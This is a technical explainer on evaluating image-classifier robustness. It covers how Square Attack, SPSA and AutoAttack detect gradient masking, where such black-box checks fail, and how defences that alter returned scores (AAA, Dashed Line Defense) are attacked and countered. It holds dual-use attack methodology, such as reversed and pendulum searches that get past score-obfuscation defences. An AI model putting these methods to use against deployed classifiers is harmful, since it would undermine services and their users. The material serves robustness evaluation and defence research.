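Square Attack avoids saturation because it compares margins and needs no gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every margin by 100, but it doesn't change which of two margins is smaller, so the attack keeps and discards the same squares.

This depends on which scores the attacker sees. At a margin of 20, the softmax probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are about 0.999999998 and 0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic their difference rounds to exactly 1, and it still does if a square lowers the margin to 19, so an attack that compared probabilities would discard that square. Torchattacks computes the margin from the logits, where the drop from 20 to 19 is visible. PGD with the CW loss has the same advantage.

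The size of the jumps matters more on rugged surfaces. On the rippled surface described earlier, Square Attack would compare the loss only at the two ends of the range. Those two losses differ by about 0.80, far too much for ripples of 0.05 to hide. The attack would find a cliff near one end of the range just as easily, because it jumps over the flat stretch where PGD has no gradient to follow.

The search is harder with thousands of colour values, and Square Attack can still get stuck. It never accepts a change that raises the margin, so it makes no progress when no single square would lower it. If every nearby square gives exactly the same margin, the attack can only keep trying squares at random.

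### Black-box attacks that estimate gradients

Many score-based attacks don't use the model's internals but still follow the gradient, which they estimate by measuring how the loss changes when the image changes slightly. Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by raising and lowering each colour value in turn would take 6,144 queries, more than Square Attack's entire query limit in AutoAttack.

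SPSA, the method that Uesato and colleagues used, changes all the values at once. Each sample draws a random pattern v of plus and minus ones, then evaluates the loss f at two points, a distance δ either way along the pattern:

g = [ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

The fraction is the average slope along the pattern, and multiplying it by v gives a rough estimate of the slope for each colour value. The attacker averages many such estimates, takes a step and projects the result back into the permitted region, as in PGD.

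With a very small δ, this estimate reproduces the model's gradient along with any masking, but with a larger δ it can be more useful than the true gradient. On the rippled surface, the ripples can shift the estimated slope by at most 0.05/δ per level, and the underlying trend is 0.05 per level, so the estimate always has the right sign once δ exceeds one level. Uesato and colleagues make the same distinction between an exact gradient, which describes an infinitesimal region, and measurements over a finite distance. Their attacks broke masked defences, including an ImageNet defence with a non-differentiable step, whose accuracy fell from 15% to 0% at a budget of 2 levels.

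SPSA can still stop at a peak that is too low, as it did on the logit-pairing models. Mosbach and colleagues used about 1.6 million samples per image, but SPSA still left 44.8% accuracy on the MNIST model with clean logit pairing and, as mentioned earlier, 54.1% on the one with logit squeezing. Square Attack later reduced these to 6.1% and 2.6%, respectively, with at most 20,000 queries. Whether a kind of masking affects a gradient-estimating attack thus depends on how far apart the attack takes its measurements and how the loss varies beyond that distance.

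### Why squares

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers. An attacker who changes all nine pixels can shift that sum further than one who changes only three.

For a given number of changed pixels, it helps to cover as many complete filter positions as possible. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 × 12 strip contains 10. Thirty-six scattered pixels would usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a shape as close as possible to a square always contains the most complete windows. The proof is about the largest possible change in the first layer. Whether a particular square causes that change depends on the filter's weights, and whether the change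 brings the model closer to an error depends on the later layers.

Their second choice was to use a single sign for each colour channel throughout the square. They justify it with an earlier observation that gradients tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels. Suppose that in a 10 × 10 square, raising any of the 100 red values by one level raises the margin by the same small amount. Lowering all 100 together then reduces the margin by 100 times that amount, and the attack has an even chance of drawing that sign. With independent signs, most of the effects cancel, leaving a net change of about eight times that amount on average.

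Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each choice helps by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of about 13 levels:

| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
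| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Replacing scattered pixels with squares saves the most queries. It cuts the average number of queries from 401 to 153 with independent signs, and from 339 to 73 with one sign per channel. The stripes save fewer queries on average but more than halve the median. On another network, VGG-16, the full attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

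Every variant in the table fooled the ResNet on every image, so the comparison measures only speed against an undefended model. It does not show whether, on a masked model, squares find adversarial examples that scattered changes would miss. Speed still matters when queries are limited. On the same ResNet, SignHunter, a competing attack that estimates the signs of the gradient, needed 129 queries on average, while Bandits, which estimates the gradient itself, needed 727.

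Square Attack also fooled every image on three networks with dilated convolutions, where the argument from filters might seem to fail because the filters skip pixels and so cover a wider area. The average number of queries per network was between 48 and 86.

### What the convergence result proves

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a theorem about random search. Let g be the function to minimise, here the margin, and let xₜ be the image after t steps. If the random changes meet certain conditions and their size is proportional to γ/√T for a run of T steps, then

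min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖ ≤ 2/(γ·c·√T) · [ g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) + γ²·C·L/2 ]

Here E is the average over the random draws, L limits how quickly the gradient of g can change, and C and c describe the random changes. g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) is the expected fall in the margin over the run. For a given fall, the bound shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve it. With enough steps, the search comes as close as desired to a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

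The theorem does not guarantee that Square Attack will overcome gradient masking, because a critical point need not be an adversarial example. It can be a local minimum where the margin is still positive, so the classifier is still correct. On the surface with the cliff, the gradient is already zero at the original image, so the theorem's conclusion would hold before the attack changed anything.

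The proof also covers a simpler problem than the real one. It assumes a smooth function, which excludes defences that round their input and networks that use ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at zero. It has no projection step, so it ignores the limit on how much the input can change.

It also does not cover the way Square Attack draws its changes. It requires the random changes to have some effect, on average, along every possible direction, and same-sign squares don't meet this condition. Suppose the slopes of the margin form a checkerboard, positive on the white pixels and equally negative on the black ones. A 2 × 2 square covers two of each, so their effects cancel wherever it lands. Squares with an independent sign for every value do meet the condition, but that variant needed 153 queries on average instead of 73. The case for Square Attack as a check on PGD therefore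 rests on experiments.

### Tests on models that PGD overrates

One test used the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks, but attacked them under an l-2 limit. Earlier work had found that gradient masking makes PGD ineffective there. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image:

| l-2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
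|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, even PGD with 100 starts overstated robust accuracy by at least 33.6 points. Randomness in Square Attack does not explain a gap this large, because its result had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across ten repetitions on 1,000 images at a budget of 2.0.

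SignHunter did worst because it changes every pixel by the same amount, not because of masking. An l-2 budget of 2.5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image allows a change of about 23 levels per pixel, and the network had been trained to withstand changes of up to 76.5. A better l-2 attack concentrates its budget on fewer pixels.

For l-2 perturbations, Square Attack uses a different algorithm from the l-infinity one. It picks two random square windows and removes the existing change from one, which allows a larger change in the other. In that second window, it blends the existing change with a new pattern whose two halves have opposite signs and are each strongest at the centre. The total l-2 length of the change stays at ε. The result at 2.5 therefore supports random search in general and this l-2 version in particular, but it does not test the stripes and flat squares of the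 l-infinity attack.

The logit-pairing models do test them. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the models that Mosbach and colleagues had released, with p = 0.3 and up to 20,000 queries. "Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, with larger and more numerous steps than in the single run:

| Model | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
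| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, one run of Square Attack came within two points of the strongest PGD attack on one model and beat it on the other. PGD could use up to two million gradient computations per image, a hundred times Square Attack's limit of 20,000 queries. Square Attack's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. Against logit squeezing, it left 7.2% accuracy, about the same as the 7.0% that Mosbach and colleagues had reached with one run of PGD at better settings. The Square Attack runs used a query limit four times AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack's own version might have left higher accuracy.

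Square Attack also revealed a weakness in post-averaging, a defence that classifies an image by averaging the model's outputs at random points around it. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but under Square Attack it fell to 15.8% and 0.4%. Because the defence is randomised, chance errors may account for part of the drop.

Given enough queries, random search can match gradient-based attacks even on adversarially trained models. With 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25% on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at an l-infinity budget of 76.5 levels. The best white-box attack known at the time reduced it to 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the previous best of 93.33%. This took up to a million queries per image, 200 times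 AutoAttack's limit.

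## What the black-box attack adds and what its result proves

Researchers have measured Square Attack's contribution to AutoAttack in two ways. Croce and Hein ran it alone on every image and reported the robust accuracy of 49 models against it. Melis and colleagues ran it after the gradient attacks on four models and counted how many more images the models misclassified.

### Square Attack on its own

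Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's evaluation, beating the best gradient attack by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. It tied with targeted APGD-DLR on the ninth, where both reduced accuracy to 0%. Running all four attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points more than Square Attack alone on any model, so the three gradient attacks succeeded on almost no inputs where Square Attack had failed.

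The widest gap was on a model by Jang and colleagues, where accuracy was 88.00% under Square Attack and 93.56% under targeted APGD-DLR. Too little searching explains part of such gaps. When Croce and Hein ran APGD with cross-entropy from five starting points instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 94.05% to 92.45%, still well above 88%.

Among the other 40 models, Square Attack was the strongest attack only once, against a defence called k-winners-take-all. On most of the rest, it can have added very little to the combined result. For example, on a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD-DLR alone left 59.54% accuracy and all four attacks together left 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000. On all six models trained for l-2 robustness, targeted APGD-DLR alone left the same accuracy as all four attacks.

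### A defence that breaks gradients on purpose

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, wanted a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that they would still exist but be hard for an attacker to find. Their method changes only the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, sets every negative output of a layer to zero. K-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In their main tests, k was 10% or 20% of the layer.

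Suppose a layer has outputs of 2.00, 1.50, 1.49 and 0.30, and k is 2. The next layer receives 2.00 and 1.50. A tiny change to the image raises the third output to 1.51, so it replaces the second. If the next layer multiplies the second output by 1 and the third by −1, their joint contribution jumps from 1.50 to −1.51. ReLU causes no such jump, because it switches an output off when that output is already zero.

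The gradient doesn't reflect the jump because, before the change, neither the third output nor its slope contributes to the next layer. The network is exactly linear between jumps, so the gradient is correct, but only up to the next jump.

How far that is depends on the width of the layer. For a layer with random weights and m inputs, Xiao and colleagues prove that a change to the input almost certainly alters the set of winners once the width is at least of the order of

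(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

Here γ is the share of outputs the layer keeps, and β measures the size of the change as the squared length of its component perpendicular to the input, divided by the squared length of the input. The theorem implies that a wider layer has jumps closer together. It covers one untrained layer, but plots of the loss around test images show that trained k-WTA networks also have very jagged surfaces.

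In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the margin at a much smaller scale, moving an image in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the colour range, or about a quarter of one colour level. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value, then jumped again. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

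Croce and Hein tested a k-WTA network that classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly and had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 39.99% and targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 32.34%, while FAB did not reduce it. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack compares margins at points up to 16 pixel levels apart, so the many small jumps in the margin between those points barely affect it.

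Even so, 5,000 queries were too few. Square Attack lowered the figure to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when run with ten starts of up to 10,000 queries each.

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defence. At each of 100 PGD steps, they estimated the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8 levels, which averages out the jumps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained k-WTA network, and to 0% on one with ordinary training. They tested a ResNet-18, whereas Croce and Hein had tested a DenseNet-121, so the figures are not directly comparable. The attack also used about two million evaluations per image, 400 times Square Attack's limit in AutoAttack.

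The result means k-WTA made adversarial training less effective, since the same training with ordinary activations produces a substantially robust model. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect in several defences that combined adversarial training with another component. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

### What it adds after the other attacks

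Croce and Hein's figures show how strong each attack is alone, but not how much they overlap. On the k-WTA network, the two APGD attacks might have fooled the model on many different images, which would leave less for Square Attack to add. Melis and colleagues measured the overlap directly by recording the success rate after each stage. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, without random starting points:

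| Model | Success before Square Attack | Success after | Passes per image before | Passes per image after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 32.2% | 32.2% | 3,290 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 41.4% | 41.4% | 2,859 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 41.9% | 41.9% | 2,848 | 5,755 |
| ResNet-18 with masked gradients | 75.6% | 86.5% | 1,267 | 1,818 |

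On the three robust models, Square Attack doubled the computation and broke no additional images. Other settings, including l-2 budgets, changed its contribution by at most one image in a thousand.

Square Attack fooled the masked model on nearly half of the images where the gradient attacks had failed. Across the four settings Melis and colleagues tried, the gain was between 9.6 and 10.9 points. But this model is another k-WTA network, so outside MNIST the evidence that Square Attack can add a lot to AutoAttack comes from two networks with the same unusual defence.

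Melis and colleagues recommend keeping the full set for cases where an evaluator suspects masked gradients. But a gain from Square Attack is itself one of the usual reasons to suspect them. A compromise that needs less compute would be to run Square Attack on about a hundred of the surviving images. If it fooled the model on nearly half of them, as it did here, the problem would be obvious.

### When Square Attack succeeds and gradients fail

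If Square Attack fools the model on an image after APGD has failed, APGD overstated the robust accuracy. APGD may have failed because the gradients are masked, but it may also have had too few starts, as on some MNIST models, or a poorly chosen loss. Square Attack's success is strong evidence of masking only if the evaluator has already tried other losses and more starts.

Comparing total scores can also hide images on which Square Attack succeeds and APGD fails. If APGD fools a model on 40 of 100 images and Square Attack fools it on 34, Square Attack looks like the weaker attack. But if APGD failed on five of those 34 images, the APGD evaluation wrongly counted those five as robust. Comparing the attacks image by image is better because it reveals these errors.

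### When Square Attack does no better

Researchers often reason in the other direction as well:

1. If the gradients were masked, Square Attack would do better than PGD.
2. Square Attack does not do better than PGD.
3. Therefore the gradients are not masked, and the PGD result is reliable.

The first premise is false. It assumes that Square Attack would find most of the adversarial examples that PGD misses, and that it would do so within its query limit. It also has to make up for all the images on which PGD succeeds and it does not. Three CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's evaluation show how badly the argument can go wrong. One is the model by Carmon and colleagues. The others are a defence by Kim and Wang and the first of two models by Wang and Zhang:

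| Model | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | Difference | Full set | Overestimate by APGD with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 66.63% | 4.9 points | 59.53% | at least 2.2 points |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 61.30% | 4.7 points | 34.22% | at least 22.4 points |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 64.22% | 5.1 points | 29.35% | at least 29.7 points |

Square Attack is about five points weaker than APGD on all three models. APGD's robustness estimate was nearly right for the first model and far too high for the other two, but an evaluator who ran only these two attacks would have no reason to trust one model more than another.

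The comparison is still useful. Croce and Hein's main results include 28 CIFAR-10 models with l-infinity budgets. For nine of them, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was at least 10 points higher than under the full set of attacks. Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19. So in this sample, a win for Square Attack always indicated a large overestimate, but two of the nine large overestimates occurred without a win.

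Other pairs of attacks can mislead even more. On a model by Chan and colleagues, accuracy was 58.13% under FAB, which uses gradients, and 71.43% under Square Attack, which does not. The same reasoning would have found no sign of gradient masking, but the full AutoAttack set reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

### False reassurance in published work

Xiao and colleagues used this argument for k-WTA, with a different black-box attack. They built adversarial examples on a separate VGG-19 network and transferred them to their own. The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 73.4% accuracy on these examples, compared with 50.7% under the strongest white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues had found some gradient-based defences weaker against black-box attacks, but Xiao and colleagues wrote that they had not observed this in k-WTA networks. Even adversarial examples from an independently trained copy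 of the target network fooled it less often than white-box attacks did.

k-WTA deliberately masks gradients, but the black-box test failed to detect this. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a transfer attack works well only if the two networks are very similar, and that two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally if they start training from different random weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the original test as weak and points out that it did not consider an attacker who could query the network.

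*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) still relies on this argument in proposing a defence for malware detectors. Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, succeeded 18.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the consistency between these rates and those of white-box attacks indicates "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Weak results from black-box attacks can't establish that the defence is robust, though it may well be.

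### Masked gradients or the wrong loss?

One could object that the models by Kim and Wang and by Wang and Zhang are not masked, and that APGD was just using the wrong loss. Gradient attacks do succeed against them. On Kim and Wang's model, APGD with five starts left 54.8% accuracy with cross-entropy, about 53% with the CW loss and 48.4% with untargeted DLR, while nine targeted runs with DLR left 35.9%. On Wang and Zhang's model, the same attacks left 57.2%, about 55%, 40.3% and 33.6%, in that order.

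Saturation can't be the main cause, because the CW loss avoids it and helped very little. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation. The gradient of the margin combines the gradients of the correct class's logit and the highest wrong logit. If these point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, which can be the wrong one.

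Suppose a cat picture has a margin of 1 over "dog", and an attacker can change one colour value by up to 8 levels. Raising the value by one level lowers the cat logit by 0.30 and the dog logit by 0.25. The margin falls by 0.05, so PGD raises the value. After two levels, the cat logit stops falling but the dog logit keeps falling, so PGD gets stuck at a margin of 0.9.

Lowering the value would have worked. Suppose lowering it raises the cat logit by 0.6 over the first two levels and doesn't change it after that, but raises the dog logit by 2 over all eight. The margin is then 1 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.4, so the model misclassifies the picture. An attack that tried only to raise the dog logit would have lowered the value from the start.

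Ma and colleagues built an attack on this idea. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it changes only one of the two logits, alternating between them from run to run, and it then switches to the full margin. They also gave the same two-stage loss to SPSA, the gradient-estimating black-box attack. The table gives robust accuracy on three defences, with Croce and Hein's Square Attack results for comparison:

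| Attack | Kim and Wang | Feature scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.9% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| SPSA | 62.1% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Square Attack | 61.3% | 59.1% | 66.9% |
| SPSA, two-stage loss | 51.2% | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Gradient attack, two-stage loss | 39.9% | 42.2% | 45.1% |

Ordinary SPSA did worse than PGD on all three models, so it did not reveal a problem. Square Attack exposed two of them. The result of a black-box check therefore depends on which attack the evaluator picks. The improvement in SPSA also shows that an attack can avoid the model's gradients and still be weakened by a bad loss. Square Attack keeps or rejects changes by comparing margins, so it may have the same weakness on Kim and Wang's model, though these results do not prove it.

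Ma and colleagues also ran Athalye and colleagues' standard checks for obfuscated gradients on Kim and Wang's model. PGD succeeded more often than the single-step FGSM, and it always succeeded when there was no limit on perturbation size. Transferred adversarial examples fooled the model only 9.9% of the time. Ma and colleagues then took 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, tried 100,000 random points around each, and found no errors. The model passed every check even though PGD had overstated its robust accuracy by more than 25 points.

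Whether this counts as gradient masking depends partly on the definition. Ma and colleagues call it a type of masking but distinguish it from obfuscated gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also uses "gradient masking" for failures that a different loss can fix, such as those on its ballot classifiers.

An attacker needs only a better loss against Kim and Wang's model, because the gradients of its individual logits are useful. The gradients of a k-WTA network describe only a tiny region, so an attacker has to smooth them or search without them. But if models with a bad loss do not count as masked, a model can correctly pass a check for masking even though its PGD figure is far too high. An evaluator measuring robustness therefore needs to rule out both masking and a bad loss.

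### Why Square Attack trails on sound models

The seven-point gap between Square Attack and the full set of attacks on the model by Carmon and colleagues is normal when gradients are useful. This is because one gradient computation shows which way to move every colour value, while each Square Attack query shows only whether a single random change lowered the margin.

By the end of Square Attack's run in AutoAttack, each square covers 16 pixels, or 48 colour values. One square can therefore correct at most 1.6% of the image's values, and only if all 16 values in each colour channel need the same sign, whereas a gradient attack can set each value separately.

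The convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues contains a bound that shows how this scales. For squares of side h with independent signs, the average overlap between a random change and the gradient, measured by the absolute value of their dot product, is at least

√2 · c · ε · h² / d

times the gradient's length. Here c is the number of colour channels and d is the number of colour values in the image. For a square of a given size, the guaranteed progress shrinks as the image gets larger. This is only a minimum, and the real attack uses squares with one sign per channel, but the results follow the same pattern. Square Attack was the strongest attack on MNIST, where an image has 784 values. On an ImageNet model with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, where an image has about 150,000, it left 46.8% accuracy and the full set left 27.6%. The models and budgets also differ, so image size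 may not explain the whole gap.

This handicap makes the black-box check less sensitive. Square Attack trailed APGD with cross-entropy by 4 to 9 points on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the evaluation, and by almost 16 on the ImageNet model. Masking can therefore inflate a PGD result by several points, and by many more on large images, before Square Attack succeeds on more images than PGD does.

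### Reporting each attack separately

AutoAttack's combined score does not show which attack produced it, and the score may be a much looser upper bound on robustness when it depends on Square Attack. On the k-WTA network, the combined score of 18.50% looks like modest but real robustness. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34%. A reader who saw these figures would have good reason to try more queries or a smoothed gradient, either of which would have lowered the score much further.

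Researchers can report the attacks' results in two ways. Croce and Hein ran each attack on all the images, which allows a fair comparison but takes more computation. Melis and colleagues reported the total after each stage, which only requires counting the surviving images during a normal run. A large drop between APGD with cross-entropy and targeted APGD-DLR suggests that the loss, or the lack of targets, limited the first attack, while a large drop at the last stage suggests that the gradients were the problem.

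*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes AutoAttack as a set of gradient-based attacks, naming only the two APGD versions, and treats Square Attack as a separate test. Separating the gradient-free result makes it easy for readers to compare. It also means that "AutoAttack" can include a black-box attack in one paper but not in another, so the name alone doesn't show which attacks an evaluator ran.

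## Where the black-box check fails

Square Attack needs enough queries to search the image, scores that fall as the image gets closer to being misclassified, and consistent scores when it compares images. When any of these is missing, the attack can fail on a fragile model. If the model's gradients are also masked, AutoAttack as a whole will overstate the model's robustness.

### When 5,000 queries are too few

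AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries whatever the size of the image. The attack uses each query to decide whether to keep or discard one square. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, fewer than the number of queries. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, about 30 for every query.

Squares let the search change many values at once, but they limit how fine a pattern it can build. By the end of an AutoAttack run, the squares are 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 but 25 pixels wide on ImageNet. After the initial stripes, finer patterns on ImageNet can therefore arise only where squares happen to overlap.

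The convergence result from Andriushchenko and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the number of steps the attack needs grows with image size. For squares of a fixed side with independent signs, the bound on the gradient after T steps is proportional to d/√T, where d is the number of colour values in the image. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows 49-fold, so T must grow by a factor of 49², or about 2,400, to keep the bound the same. This is a worst case, and AutoAttack's squares grow with the image, so the number of steps needed in practice probably rises more slowly.

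The limit matters even for undefended models. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) tested ordinary vision transformers, a common type of image network, in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. PGD reduced their accuracy to about 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack reduced it to 1% on CIFAR-10 but only to 18% on ImageNet. The perturbation budget was smaller on ImageNet (4/255 instead of 8/255), so image size may not be the only cause of the difference.

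On robust ImageNet models the shortfall is larger. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured how often attacks succeeded on adversarially trained models at 4/255, using 5,000 images:

| Model | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50 | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 25.98% |

Square Attack succeeded between 33% and 41% as often as AutoAttack, whose gradient attacks found the remaining adversarial examples. On a model with the same adversarial examples but fully masked gradients, the gradient attacks would not find these, and an evaluator might measure a success rate of 16% when the true rate was at least 44%.

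*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on its models and calls this expected. Because the result was expected, it does little to rule out gradient masking.

### Scores that do not change

Square Attack keeps a change only if the new margin is strictly lower than the best so far, so it discards ties. Suppose a two-class model returns probabilities rounded to two decimal places. At a margin of 8, the probability of "cat" is 0.9997, which rounds to 1.00. A square that lowers the margin to 6 brings the probability to 0.9975, which also rounds to 1.00, so the attack discards it. The probability rounds to 1.00 at every margin above about 5.3, so the search gets no guidance until a single square takes the margin below that level.

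Saturated probabilities produce the same ties without deliberate rounding. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* often returned exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, so an attack without access to the logits might never improve on its initial striped perturbation.

### Defences that alter the scores

Some defences protect online services that return confidence scores with their answers by deliberately changing those scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence, AAA, that adjusts the logits after classification. The predicted class almost never changes, so nearly all of the model's adversarial examples remain.

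AAA divides the range of possible margins into intervals 6 units wide and reverses the order within each one. If m is the true margin and a the midpoint of its interval, the simplest version aims to display

displayed margin = a − (m − a)

Between 0 and 6, the displayed margin is the true margin reflected about the midpoint, 3, so a true margin of 4 appears as 2. The attack keeps only squares that lower the displayed margin. It therefore discards a square that lowers the true margin to 3, which appears as 3, but keeps one that raises it to 5, which appears as 1. The search moves away from misclassification and can leave this interval only if a single square pushes the true margin past one of its ends.

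Chen and colleagues tested AAA on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 0.09%. AAA raised accuracy under the same attack to 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained model. An evaluator who relied on Square Attack would therefore choose the model with altered scores over the adversarially trained one.

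Chen and colleagues designed AAA to obstruct attackers who see only a service's scores, and they state that it does not improve worst-case robustness. They add that it would raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner". This is because a gradient computed from the displayed margin would also point the wrong way. AAA can thus misdirect both gradient attacks and Square Attack at once, without any randomness.

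An attacker who suspects such a defence can search for higher margins instead of lower ones. In Chen and colleagues' test with 100 queries, this lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then made a second version in which the displayed margin follows a wave, moving with the true margin in some places and against it in others. Against this version, the reversed search left accuracy at 76.41%.

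The wave did not hold up for long. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, introduced the Pendulum attack, which switches direction whenever a set number of attempts in a row have failed. It climbs out of each dip in the wave, then descends again on the other side. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used the same tactic. They tested several defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended model classified correctly, with a budget of about 13 levels and 2,500 queries. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of four versions of Square Attack:

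| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | With reversals | Lowest of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| AAA, straight lines | 73.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave | 52.4% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense, their own proposal, cuts each interval into narrow strips. The displayed margin rises with the true margin in half of the strips and falls in the other half. With their settings, a true margin of 2.95 appears as 3.87, one of 2.80 as 0.96 and one of 2.60 as 1.02. The search therefore accepts the move from 2.95 to 2.80 but rejects the move to 2.60. No smaller positive margin can appear below 0.96, so from this point the search can accept only a misclassification or a move that raises the true margin.

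More queries may not help against this. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the ordinary search's chance of success against a version of the defence that picks between the two kinds of display at random. The proof assumes that the margin starts at 6 or more and that every step changes it by less than some amount s. If the two displays are equally likely and s is 0.5, the chance is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. In the experiments, Square Attack succeeded on about 28% of images, so these assumptions did not hold for every image.

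The Dashed Line Defense doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it never changes the predicted class. Every adversarial example for the undefended model also fools the defended one. The defended model's true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 1.6%, and even the strongest of the four attacks overstated it by more than 59 points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label.

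*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that uses the model's own gradients to work out which false scores would mislead an attacker most. The defence then adjusts the returned probabilities, within a limit, and keeps the top class the same. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of about 13 levels and 1,000 queries, this lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%.

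They also derive a lower bound on how often a random search misjudges a step. Let θ be the angle between the gradient of the true margin and the gradient of the displayed margin. For very small steps in random directions, the search gets the sign of the change wrong at least θ/180° of the time. In their ImageNet tests, many angles were near 50°, which would mean an error on at least 28% of steps. The guarantee weakens as steps get larger, and Square Attack takes large steps, so the measured success rates are better evidence than the theorem.

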